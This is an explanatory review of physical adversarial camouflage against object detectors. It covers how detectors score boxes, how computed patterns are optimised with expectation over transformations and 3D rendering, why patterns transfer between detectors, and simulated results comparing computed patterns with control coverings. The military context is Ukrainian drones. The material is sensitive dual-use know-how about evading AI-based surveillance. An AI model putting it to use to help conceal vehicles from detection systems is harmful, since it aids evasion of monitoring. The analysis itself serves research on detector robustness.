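# Physical adversarial camouflage against object detectors: does it hide things, and does it still work after retraining?

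## What it means to hide an object from a detector

Physical adversarial camouflage is paint, film, print or fabric that people put on a vehicle, or wear, to stop an object detector from reporting what is underneath. An object detector is software that draws a box around each object it finds in an image and gives the box a class, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Surveillance cameras, drones and self-driving cars use such software. The camouflage does not have to fool people, and many of the patterns are easy for them to notice. Research on it began in the late 2010s. How well it works has become a practical question since Russian forces in Ukraine began painting trucks in vivid stripes. Experts interviewed by the broadcaster RFE/RL said the stripes were an attempt to confuse the AI systems of Ukrainian drones.

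### From an image to a list of boxes

A modern detector is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on images in which people have drawn and labelled the boxes. It computes a fixed number of candidate boxes for any image, even one of an empty sky (*MetaDetect*, 2020). The first version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of detectors, divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes for each cell, which makes 98 candidates (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision*, 2023). Other detectors centre several boxes of different sizes and shapes on every point of a finer grid, and hundreds or thousands of them may overlap a single object.

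Each candidate has a position, a size and a set of scores. Many detectors compute a score for each class and an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD produce all of these outputs in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first select regions with high objectness, then classify their contents with a second network.

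Two filters reduce the candidate boxes to the final list. The confidence threshold discards every box whose score falls below a set value. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats with the boxes still left until it has processed them all. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Some newer detectors, those built on the transformer architecture, learn to output one box per object and don't need non-maximum suppression (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, 2024). They still score each box and apply a threshold.

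The merging step keeps only one box per object, which makes the object harder to hide because another box can replace the one a pattern suppresses. Suppose that 300 candidate boxes cover a truck and that a pattern lowers the best one's score from 0.92 to 0.05. Non-maximum suppression would have deleted the next best box, at 0.90, as a duplicate. Now it keeps that box, and the detector still reports the truck with a score of 0.90. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that a pattern must suppress all the overlapping candidates at once, a much harder task than changing the single label that an image classifier assigns to a whole picture. When they computed their own patterns, they therefore minimised a sum over all candidates.

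An object is hidden when every candidate detection that covers it scores below the threshold. Whoever runs the detector sets the threshold. Lowering it brings back weak candidates but also causes more false alarms.

### Average precision and miss rate

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew. A box counts as a true positive (TP) if its class is right and it overlaps the hand-drawn box sufficiently, often with an IoU of at least 0.5. Any other box is a false positive (FP), and a real object without a matching box is a false negative (FN). Three ratios follow:

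- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported boxes that are right;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector reports;
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), which equals 1 − recall.

All three hold for one fixed threshold, while average precision (AP) covers the whole range of thresholds. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) explain in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* that AP is calculated by varying the threshold, computing precision and recall at each value, plotting one against the other, and taking the area under the curve. With several classes, researchers average the areas, and many call the result mAP. The benchmark that most studies use, Microsoft's COCO collection of labelled photographs, also averages over ten IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95, while AP50 uses 0.50 alone. Scores from these two conventions are not comparable.

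AP and miss rate can diverge, as this example with ten invented vehicles shows. The table gives the detector's highest score for each vehicle in plain paint and under a covering.

| Vehicle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Covered | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

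The covering halves the mean confidence. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector still reports all ten vehicles, so the miss rate is 0% in both rows. At a threshold of 0.50, it would miss seven of the ten covered vehicles and none of the plain ones. A different covering might leave the confidence for vehicles 1 to 8 unchanged and lower it to 0.10 for the last two. Mean confidence would then fall only to 0.74, but the detector would miss two vehicles at either threshold.

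If the detector also reports two false alarms, a shed that scores 0.50 and a stack of crates that scores 0.35, both rank below every plain vehicle and AP is 1.0. When the vehicles are covered, the shed outranks seven of them and the crates outrank two, so AP drops to about 0.9. At the threshold of 0.25, the detector still outputs the same twelve boxes, but in a different order.

In physical tests, too, a detector's score or AP can fall without the object being hidden. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a full-size car in a computed pattern for *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In one of their examples, the confidence score fell from 0.90 to 0.74, but the detector still found the car because the detection threshold was 0.25. For Faster R-CNN, AP50 fell from 97.4 to 92.0, but the miss rate also fell, from 13.6% to 10.4%,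 when it should have risen. They attribute this partly to the detector's high miss rate on the bare car and to the week between the two sets of photographs. When Wu and colleagues photographed people in patterned shirts, the detectors often reported one person as several fragmentary boxes, which lowers AP without hiding anyone. They therefore also counted an attack as a full success if no box appeared and a partial success if the box covered less than half of the person.

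Many studies instead report an attack success rate, though definitions vary. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), which tested a printed pattern on a full-size Audi, defines it as the share of vehicles detected in normal paint that the detector misses when they are camouflaged. This excludes vehicles that the detector already misses in normal paint. If a detector misses two of ten vehicles in normal paint, and misses those two and three more in camouflage, the miss rate in camouflage is 50% (five of ten) and the attack success rate is 37.5% (three of eight).

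### Missing an object and misnaming it

Nguyen and colleagues sort attacks on detectors by whether they make real objects vanish from the output, add non-existent objects to it, or give real objects the wrong class. Camouflage is meant to make objects vanish, but in tests the detector often still finds the object and misclassifies it. For example, some of the detectors that Di and colleagues tried drew a box on the wrapped car but labelled it "vase", "skateboard" or "suitcase".

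Whether a wrong label hides an object depends on how the boxes are used. If the system passes on only boxes marked "car" or "truck", a truck marked "skateboard" is lost just as if it had no box. If a person looks at every box, the label hardly matters, because the box shows where the truck is. The score also depends on what is counted. Scoring by class records a missed truck and a false skateboard, whereas scoring by location alone records a successful detection. *TOG* (2020), a study of attacks that alter image pixels directly, found that erasing the boxes reduced recall, while keeping the boxes and swapping their labels reduced precision.

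A covering can look far more effective than it is if misclassified objects are counted as hidden. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on photographs of 15 classes of uncamouflaged military vehicle and tested it on vehicles under foliage, nets and multi-spectral covers. AP fell from 86.6 to 56.8. But most of the pictures were ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle was still clearly visible, and the researchers say the main difficulty was telling similar classes apart. Six of the seven classes in the camouflage test have a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks. The loss of thirty points of AP is mostly due to confusion between armoured vehicles, and is little evidence of how many vehicles the detector missed.

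### The kinds of covering

Dazzle paint consists of bold, high-contrast shapes painted by hand, not computed against any detector. An adversarial patch is a printed area on part of an object, such as a poster or the front of a shirt, whose pattern is computed to lower a detector's scores. Patches tend to lose their effect when the camera angle changes or something blocks the view. Adversarial camouflage extends the computed pattern over most or all of the surface so that it works from many directions. Researchers usually compute it on a three-dimensional model of the vehicle and print it on film for a real one. Windows, wheels and headlights stay bare, and Di and colleagues found that detectors sometimes recognized the vehicle from these parts.

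Ordinary concealment with nets, branches or fabric covers is much older and works differently, by physically hiding parts of the vehicle and breaking up its outline. In tests by Stein and colleagues, AP was 54.1 under foliage and 60.4 under netting, but 75.4 under multi-spectral covers, which change the surface and leave most of the shape intact. Printed film also leaves the shape intact, so it can only work through colour and texture.

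Any covering hides some of the object's normal appearance, whatever is printed on it. Careful studies therefore include a control pattern, which is a covering of the same size that was not optimized to fool a detector. Wu and colleagues' controls included a grey rectangle, random noise and a crop from a painting by Georges Seurat. Only the difference in detection between the optimized pattern and its control can be attributed to the optimization.

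### What the designer of the pattern knows

An attacker needs a detector to compute a pattern against. In a white-box attack, as Nguyen and colleagues define it, the attacker knows everything about the target, including its architecture, weights and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no inside knowledge and can at most submit images and observe the resulting boxes. The attacker then usually computes the pattern against one or more publicly available detectors and hopes that it also works on the target. Success of this kind is called transfer. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the target.

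*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses white-box attacks because they show the worst case for a detector's owner. White-box results are a poor guide to what a vehicle crew could expect against a drone whose software it has never examined. The car that Di and colleagues wrapped is closer to that situation, because they computed its pattern against YOLOv3 and tested it on six other detectors. The distinction between known and unknown detectors doesn't apply to dazzle paint, which has no target detector.

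### What "surviving retraining" can mean

The question "does it survive retraining?" can refer to any of three experiments, and a pattern may pass one and fail another.

Training normally starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same images produce different weights. Wu and colleagues retrained standard detectors from scratch and found that patterns computed against the downloaded versions also worked well against the retrained ones, so the patterns evidently did not depend on one particular training run. But neither the old detectors nor the new ones had been trained on the patterns, so the result does not show whether the patterns would still work once a detector's owner has photographs of them to train on.

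In retraining with exposure, the detector's owner adds labelled pictures of vehicles covered in the pattern to the training set. The pictures can be synthetic. Stein and colleagues used image-editing models to add nets, foliage and multi-spectral covers to photographs of bare vehicles. When a quarter of the training mix was edited this way, average precision (AP) on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, still well below the 86.6 for bare ones. Drawing black bars across the photographs raised AP to 62.6, so part of the gain came from training on partly covered vehicles of any sort. A computed pattern offers durable concealment if the detector's miss rate stays raised after such training.

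After a detector has been retrained on one camouflage pattern, the user of the camouflage can switch to a new one. If the new pattern is computed against the current detector, including its defences, it is an adaptive attack. Zheng and colleagues report that adaptive attacks got past existing patch defences to a substantial degree, though most of the defences they tested locate and remove the patch rather than retrain the detector. A new pattern can restore concealment even when the old one has stopped working entirely. How long that lasts depends on whether one side can repaint its vehicles faster than the other can collect images and retrain, and on how well training on one pattern prepares the detector for the next.

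## Theory: two reasons a pattern might work, and what each predicts about retraining

How long a pattern keeps working after retraining depends on why it worked before. One possible reason is optimisation. Software adjusted the colours until a detector's scores fell, so the pattern affects particular features that the detector computes. The other is unfamiliarity. Training ties the detector's scores to how vehicles usually look, so a strange surface can lower them even if nobody optimised it. Most optimised patterns also look strange, so the same pattern can work for both reasons.

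### Optimising a pattern

The software places a trial pattern on pictures of the object, runs the detector, and works out for every pixel of the pattern whether a slight change of colour would raise or lower the scores. It shifts each pixel a little in the direction that lowers them, then repeats the cycle many times. A pattern fitted to one picture in this way is brittle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, noted that earlier attacks often failed after a small change of viewpoint. Their remedy, expectation over transformations, lowers the average score over many randomly altered versions of the scene. Most later work on camouflage uses some form of it. In general terms, the software looks for the pattern P that minimises

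E[ S(I, t(P)) ] + γ · V(P)

Here, I is a picture drawn at random from a large collection, and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness. S is the detection score with the transformed pattern in the picture, and E is the average over the random draws. V measures how rough the pattern is, usually by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and γ sets the weight given to smoothness relative to a low score.

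S has to cover every candidate box on the object. In Wu and colleagues' version, a candidate adds nothing to the sum once its score is well below the threshold, so the optimisation doesn't keep lowering the scores of boxes that the detector would already discard.

The smoothness term has more than one purpose. Wu and colleagues include it because shrinking a detailed pattern to fit a small figure skips some of its pixels, and without the term those pixels would keep their random starting colours. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) uses it to make the camouflage look more natural.

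The transformations can also include printing errors. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next, so they added random colour errors, along with camera noise and changes in lighting. A pattern that needs one exact shade does badly on average under such errors, so the optimisation moves away from it. They tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle and baseball. An image classifier had recognised plain prints of both every time. In 100 photographs of the patterned turtle from many viewpoints, it gave the intended wrong label, "rifle", in 82, another wrong label in 16, and the right one in 2. For the baseball, the figures were 59, 31 and 10.

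Athalye and colleagues report that making a pattern robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the surface. This is probably one reason why patterns meant to work outdoors and from all sides are so conspicuous. Their target was a classifier, which is easier to fool than a detector.

### What three-dimensional rendering adds

Software can imitate most views of a flat poster by stretching and tilting a picture. A vehicle has curved panels, and each camera position shows a different part of them, so optimising its paint requires calculating where each spot on the surface will appear in the image. A renderer does this using the vehicle's shape, its surface pattern and the camera's position. Athalye and colleagues point out that, for a fixed camera position and simple lighting, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of the pattern's pixels plus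 a constant. The optimisation can therefore trace a change in the detector's score back to particular spots on the door or roof.

Early vehicle simulators did not allow this tracing. For *CAMOU* (2019), Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate both the simulator and the detector, alternating between improving the imitation and searching for the camouflage with the lowest predicted score. Wang and colleagues replaced the imitation with a renderer that allows direct tracing. Earlier designs had repeated one tile across the vehicle or covered only the roof, bonnet and doors, whereas *FCA* (Full-coverage Camouflage Attack) optimises the whole outer surface except the glass, tyres and lights.

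Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, describe two new difficulties that arise when the pattern covers the whole vehicle. A distant car fills few pixels, so optimizing for a distant view changes only scattered points of the pattern. Optimizing for different views can also change the same point in opposite ways, so the changes cancel out. Their method spreads each change to neighbouring points and removes the overlap and conflict between views, starting with the views from which the detector still finds the car most easily. In their simulation, the two steps together reduced the attacked detector's AP from 11.8 to 2.2.

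In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) address the gap between simulated and real scenes. They use Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs fitted to photographs of it. In their earlier version, a blob's colour could depend on the viewing direction, so the optimisation gave the car different patterns for different cameras, which no paint can do. The newer version separates the surface colour from the light falling on it, so that one pattern must work for every view and every kind of light.

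Lou and colleagues also point out that a pattern with a low average score can still fail completely from some directions, and that three earlier methods failed from much the same ones. They therefore make the optimisation return more often to the views that stay difficult. In simulation, this lowered AP from 9.7 to 6.8, averaged over six detectors. The average may be the wrong target altogether for someone hiding a truck, because a drone that circles the truck needs only one direction from which the pattern fails.

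### Why an uncomputed surface can also work

A neural network learns whatever regularities in its training pictures help it label them correctly, and some of these have little to do with the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this shortcut learning and traces many failures of deep learning to it. A shortcut works as long as new pictures resemble the training pictures. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites earlier research in which networks labelled the same object differently in different surroundings, and lists background and texture among the cues that networks may use in place of the object.

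Texture is the shortcut that matters most for paint. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed them to volunteers and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the type of network inside YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the shape accounted for 95.9% of people's answers, 22.1% of those from ResNet-50, a standard network, and between 17% and 43% of those from each of the other three networks.

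In a second experiment, closer to camouflage, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removes most of the original texture and largely keeps the overall shape. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right label among its top five guesses for 92.9% of ordinary pictures but only 16.4% of repainted ones, even though the styles weren't designed to fool it. Some of the drop may come from damaged outlines, but much of it must come from the unfamiliar surfaces.

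Training on the repainted pictures largely reversed the effect. Each painting style was chosen at random, so texture no longer helped the network predict the label, and it had to rely on something else. The new network reached 79.0% on repainted pictures and 82.6% on ordinary ones, and it chose the shape 81% of the time in the conflict test. Faster R-CNN's AP50 on ordinary photographs also rose from 70.7 to 75.1 when the researchers built it on a network trained with both kinds of picture.

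Later work disputes how general the texture bias is. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that pictures with conflicting cues force an artificial choice. They suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how much worse recognition became. In their tests, CNNs depended mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline and structure. Remote-sensing networks, which analyse images of the ground from above, relied more on texture.

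If Burgert and colleagues are right, an unusual colour scheme should disturb a street camera's detector less than the 2018 results suggest, because wheels and headlights are local shapes. Bold stripes could still add false edges and break up real ones. Networks use texture more in remote sensing, so paint has a better chance of working against overhead cameras, though a low-flying drone's pictures fall somewhere between satellite images and street photographs. Both studies tested image classifiers, so their percentages do not apply directly to detectors.

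Unfamiliarity alone removes evidence that the detector normally uses, but it doesn't systematically push every candidate box below the threshold. The effect can still be strong enough to mislead an experimenter. Wu and colleagues found that even a plain grey rectangle lowered AP.

### Why a computed pattern can transfer

The patterns that Wu and colleagues computed worked on detectors retrained from scratch as well as on the detectors used to compute them, and some worked on detectors of a different design. This is surprising at first, because optimising a pattern against a detector seems to predict that it will work only on that detector.

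Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an explanation based on the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

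E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0 (a different γ from the smoothness weight above).

Features that meet only the first condition are predictive but fragile. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish them from robust features, because both reduce the network's errors. Fragile features are real regularities in the data, so separate networks trained on similar data tend to learn many of the same ones. A pattern that reverses these shared features in one network then reverses them in another.

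To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture almost invisibly until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class, then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the pictures looked ordinary and their labels meaningless. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of normal test pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark where guessing would give 10%. Training on the original pictures gave 95.3%. The almost invisible changes must therefore have contained information that also holds for real photographs.

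The researchers also trained five network designs on a relabelled set of this kind, in which every image in a class received the same wrong label. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by attacks transferred from the original network.

If this account is right, retraining a detector without showing it the pattern should leave much of the pattern's effect in place, provided that the new training pictures resemble the old ones. The account is also a reason to be cautious about published transfer results. Wang et al., Liang et al. and Lou et al. all computed patterns against YOLOv3 and tested them on other detectors whose training had also included the COCO photographs. That overlap makes shared features more likely, but a drone's detector may have learned from quite different pictures.

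Lou and colleagues also tested their pattern on DINO and GLIP, which they class as vision foundation models. AP for the simulated car fell from 89.9 to 74.2 on DINO and from 93.9 to 67.5 on GLIP. On the five other conventional detectors, it started between 57.1 and 74.0 and ended between 2.1 and 25.2. Weaker sharing of features could explain the difference. But DINO and GLIP also detected the plain car much better than those five did, so the pattern had to counteract stronger evidence of a car.

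Some attacks do not fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed image changes that fool one network without using such features and do not transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. Any part of a pattern's effect that depends on a blind spot should vanish when the owner retrains from a new random start, even if the training data include no pictures of the pattern. Wu and colleagues also found that transfer was asymmetric. Patterns computed against YOLO detectors worked well on Faster R-CNN, but patterns computed against Faster R-CNN had much less effect on YOLO. Finally, Ilyas and colleagues studied tiny changes to whole images, so applying their explanation to bold paint on a truck is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

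### The parts that stay visible

Paint and film leave the vehicle's outline, wheels and windows visible, so a detector that relied on these parts should still detect a painted truck. This is the main theoretical objection to both mechanisms.

Some simulated results support it. Liang and colleagues found every pattern they tested less effective from low camera angles, and they attribute this to uncovered parts such as tyres, which "act as strong cues for detection". At ground level, an earlier computed pattern called ACTIVE reduced AP from 97.6 to 65.2. From 45 degrees above the horizon, where the tyres are harder to see, it reduced AP from 85.4 to zero. Lou and colleagues also found directions from which every pattern works poorly, and they likewise attribute these to the vehicle's geometry and uncovered areas. Bare parts also sometimes led to detection of the full-size car that Di and colleagues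 wrapped.

However, a detector can miss an object even when parts of it are visible. The patterns that Wu and colleagues made for people covered only part of the body and left the face, hands and legs bare, yet they prevented many detections. A detector combines evidence from a whole region of the image, and a computed pattern can add evidence against an object that outweighs the evidence for it. An unfamiliar surface mostly removes evidence for the object. The objection is therefore stronger against dazzle paint and other coverings that are not computed.

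Retraining on labelled pictures of camouflaged trucks should help a detector more against film than against a net. A net removes information from the image, and training cannot restore what the camera did not record. Film leaves most of the truck's shape visible. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, the feature that the pattern reverses becomes less useful, because it indicates the wrong label in the new pictures. Wheels and outlines still indicate the right label, so training should give them more weight. Theory therefore gives little reason to expect colour alone to keep hiding a truck after retraining, except where the camera is too far away or badly placed to record the shape.

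### Predictions

Both mechanisms predict that a pattern will weaken once the detector has been trained on pictures of it, so this result cannot show which mechanism was at work. Tests with control patterns and changed patterns are more informative. If optimisation matters, a control should reduce detection much less than the computed pattern, and after retraining, a new computed pattern should reduce detection more than a new covering that is merely strange. Training on pictures of one pattern corrects only the detector's reliance on the fragile features that this pattern exploits, which leaves others for the next pattern. Adversarial training goes further by recomputing the most damaging change throughout training, but it takes much more computation.

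If a pattern works mainly because it is unfamiliar to the detector, a new hand-painted design should work as well as a computed one. Retraining should also remove the advantage sooner. The experiment with random painting styles suggests that training on enough different surfaces makes a network rely less on texture in general, including textures it was not trained on.

| Test | If optimisation does the work | If unfamiliarity does the work |
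|---|---|---|
| Control pattern of the same size | Lowers detection much less than the computed pattern | Lowers detection about as much |
| Retraining without exposure | Effect mostly survives if the training data are similar; any part due to one network's blind spots disappears | Effect survives unless the new data contain more varied surfaces |
| Retraining with exposure | That pattern loses much of its effect | That pattern loses much of its effect |
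| Changed pattern after retraining | A pattern computed against the retrained detector restores the effect; an uncomputed one does little | Any sufficiently strange surface restores the effect, until training has covered enough variety |

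## Simulated tests: computed patterns against control patterns

Computed patterns are easiest to compare with controls in simulation, because software can add both to the same images, at the same size and in the same places. The total loss of AP then splits into two parts:

AP(uncovered) − AP(computed) = [AP(uncovered) − AP(control)] + [AP(control) − AP(computed)]

The first bracket is the damage done by a covering that nobody optimised. The second is the extra damage from optimisation.

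### Grey rectangles, noise and a painting

Wu and colleagues computed their patches on 10,000 COCO photographs of people. They attacked YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN. The R50-C4 version searches for objects at a single image resolution, and the R50-FPN version searches at several. The main control was a plain grey patch. The table shows each detector's AP for people, using the patch computed against that detector. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores.

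| Detector | Uncovered | Grey patch | Computed patch | Lost to grey | Lost to optimisation | Grey's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50-C4 | 78.7 | 45.9 | 24.5 | 32.8 | 21.4 | 61% |
| R50-FPN | 82.2 | 50.0 | 23.5 | 32.2 | 26.5 | 55% |
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 10.7 | 15.6 | 37.3 | 29% |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 47.8 | 25% |

A blank grey rectangle accounted for more than half of R50-FPN's loss in AP. It lowered the YOLO detectors' AP by only about 16 points, and optimisation accounted for most of their loss. Grey's share of R50-FPN's loss would be smaller if the comparison used a stronger computed patch. The patch computed against R50-FPN was not the strongest possible, since the YOLOv2 patch lowered R50-FPN's AP slightly further, to 21.5.

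Random coloured noise lowered AP less than plain grey did on every detector in the table, so not just any strange pattern will do. With noise, AP was 59.8 on R50-FPN and 52.0 on YOLOv2, against 50.0 and 48.0 with grey. Wu and colleagues also searched for the single colour that most reduced YOLOv2's AP, and it worked no better than grey (AP 48.5). Their last control was the crop from Seurat's *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, which they chose because it looks like the YOLOv2 patch. It lowered AP by 3 to 5 points more than grey on the YOLO detectors and by about 2 points less on Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv2, AP was 43.4 with the painting and 10.7 with the patch.

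Controls also change how transfer results should be read. The patch computed against R50-C4 lowered YOLOv3's AP from 81.6 to 57.6, but the grey control alone lowered it to 65.6, so only 8 of the 24 points came from optimisation. Transfer was stronger in the other direction, where the YOLOv2 patch lowered R50-FPN's AP by 28.5 points more than the grey control did.

A second experiment included vehicles and used Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled classes. AP for cars was 86.5 with no patch, 19.6 with a grey patch and 10.7 with a patch computed to hide people. The grey patch therefore lowered AP by 66.9 points, which is 88% of the 75.8 points lost with the computed patch. A patch computed for cars might have lowered AP further, but Wu and colleagues did not make one. They did compute a patch for buses, which lowered AP for buses from 82.9 to 18.4, while a grey patch lowered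 it to 26.9. For people in the same collection, the drop with a grey patch was 61% of the drop with a computed patch.

### Why the split is only rough

A grey patch hides part of the object, as a net or a branch would, and also puts something unfamiliar in the middle of it. R50-FPN lost 32.2 points with the grey patch, but the experiment cannot show how much of that loss came from each effect. Paint and film hide no part of the object, so they can work only through unfamiliarity.

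A grey patch alone lowers AP for cars to 19.6, so even a perfect computed patch can remove only another 19.6 points. This limit partly explains the 88% for cars, and optimisation might add more under a milder covering. These figures are based on AP, not miss rates.

Controls that more closely resemble the computed pattern have fewer of these problems. In their later test with printed posters, Wu and colleagues used as a control the computed patch turned upside down, which has the same colours and shapes.

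In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) compared a computed patch with a picture of the same general kind. They used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, for example of a dog, and adjusted them to lower detection scores. They treated each detector's output on unpatched images as the correct answer, so AP without a patch is 100 by definition. Averaged over nine detectors, AP was 72.8 with random noise, 66.2 with an unoptimised picture and 32.4 with a patch optimised against all nine. The unoptimised picture therefore lowered AP half as much as the optimised patch did.

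Patches that Lin and colleagues optimised against a single detector were weaker, with averages between 38.4 and 55.3. Some did worse than the unoptimised picture on a detector they weren't made for. The patch optimised against the small version of YOLOv4 left the full-size version with an AP of 68.9, compared with 63.6 for the unoptimised picture.

*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) uses plain grey patches as the baseline for measuring an attack. Pasting patches in eleven shades of grey on people lowered the AP of YOLOv10b, a newer detector, from 0.59 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper counts only the further drop below 0.52 as damage from computed patches, which excludes the loss caused by covering people. The drop from 0.59 to 0.52 is much smaller than in the 2019 tests, but it does not show that newer detectors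 are less affected by covering, because only about half the people had a patch and the AP convention is stricter.

### Controls in the same colours

The closest match between pattern and control is in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a preprint from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into cells around scattered seed points, and every spot takes the colour of its nearest seed. The result resembles angular "splinter" camouflage. Each seed keeps one colour from a fixed palette, so the optimisation can only move the seeds.

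The researchers tested five palettes, such as "Sahara" and "Night 1". For each palette they also made three control patterns with the seeds left at random positions. Each control has the same colours and number of cells as the computed pattern and covers the same area. The researchers say people cannot tell the two apart, but they did not test this. Both patterns should therefore be about equally unfamiliar to a detector, so any difference in detection should come from the optimisation.

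They computed all the patterns against YOLOv10b. They optimised one set as patches pasted onto photographs of people, and the other as clothing on computer-generated people, where the software records exactly which pixels are fabric. The table gives the range of AP across the five palettes, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pattern computed as | Tested as | AP with control | AP with computed pattern |
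|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | Pasted patch on photographs | 0.45 | 0.39–0.42 |
| Clothing | Clothing on generated people | 0.59–0.70 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Clothing | Clothing, with new backgrounds | 0.86–0.89 | 0.38–0.51 |
| Pasted patch | Clothing, with new backgrounds | 0.86–0.89 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Clothing | Pasted patch on photographs | 0.45 | 0.38–0.41 |

The optimised patterns reduced detection only slightly more than the random control patterns when pasted onto photographs, but far more when used as clothing. The largest drop was for the Night 1 palette, from 0.70 with the control to 0.26 with the optimised pattern. The researchers say this is because clothing covers more of the person than a patch does, and because it leaves the person's outline intact, so the control patterns reduce detection less.

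But area cannot be the whole explanation. The pasted-patch patterns covered the same area when the researchers used them as clothing, yet AP was only 0.06 to 0.08 below the control. The researchers suspect the photographs used to compute those patterns were too few and too similar.

Another possibility is that the clothing patterns are partly fitted to the look of the generated people. The people in the successful tests came from the same collection as those used to compute the patterns, even when the backgrounds were new. The patterns had little effect on photographs of real people, but there they were pasted on as patches, so either the different people or the different placement could explain the result. None of the tests shows the large effect on photographs of people wearing the pattern.

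The effect carried over to other detectors. On YOLO versions 9 to 12, the clothing patterns lowered AP by an average of 0.37 more than the controls did. This difference ranged from 0.18 on YOLOv9e, a large model, to 0.51 on YOLOv10s, a small one. All of these detectors belong to the same family and were trained on COCO, which makes transfer more likely.

The researchers then kept the seeds in their optimised positions and swapped the palette for one of the other four. Every recoloured pattern did only about as much damage as a random one. The recoloured patterns had the same cells and looked no more ordinary, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the original patterns' advantage over random ones. The particular combination of shapes and colours had misled the detector.

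This dependence on colour could make the patterns less effective outdoors, where dust, fading and evening light change every colour at once, although fading is a much smaller change than replacing a whole palette. When the researchers altered one colour at a time, AP changed by at most about 0.17, and some changes made the pattern more effective. They did not print any of the patterns, and they explicitly do not claim that the patterns conceal physical objects.

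### Repainted vehicles

In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) provide the most useful controls for vehicles. They repainted cars in the driving simulator CARLA with their own computed pattern, several earlier ones, a random pattern and a pattern they call "naive camouflage". They included the last two to test how well the detectors handled arbitrary surfaces. Repainting leaves the car's shape visible, so these controls show the effect of paint better than a grey rectangle can. The values are AP50 for cars, rounded to one decimal place.

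| Pattern | Computed? | YOLOv3 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | No | 90.7 | 92.2 | 87.8 | 94.3 |
| Random | No | 70.0 | 79.0 | 74.4 | 69.1 |
| Naive camouflage | No | 60.3 | 59.5 | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| DAS | Yes | 88.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| FCA | Yes | 76.9 | 76.4 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| CAMOU | Yes | 59.2 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 62.3 |
| DTA | Yes | 33.3 | 47.8 | 47.4 | 49.9 |
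| ACTIVE | Yes | 19.5 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 45.1 |

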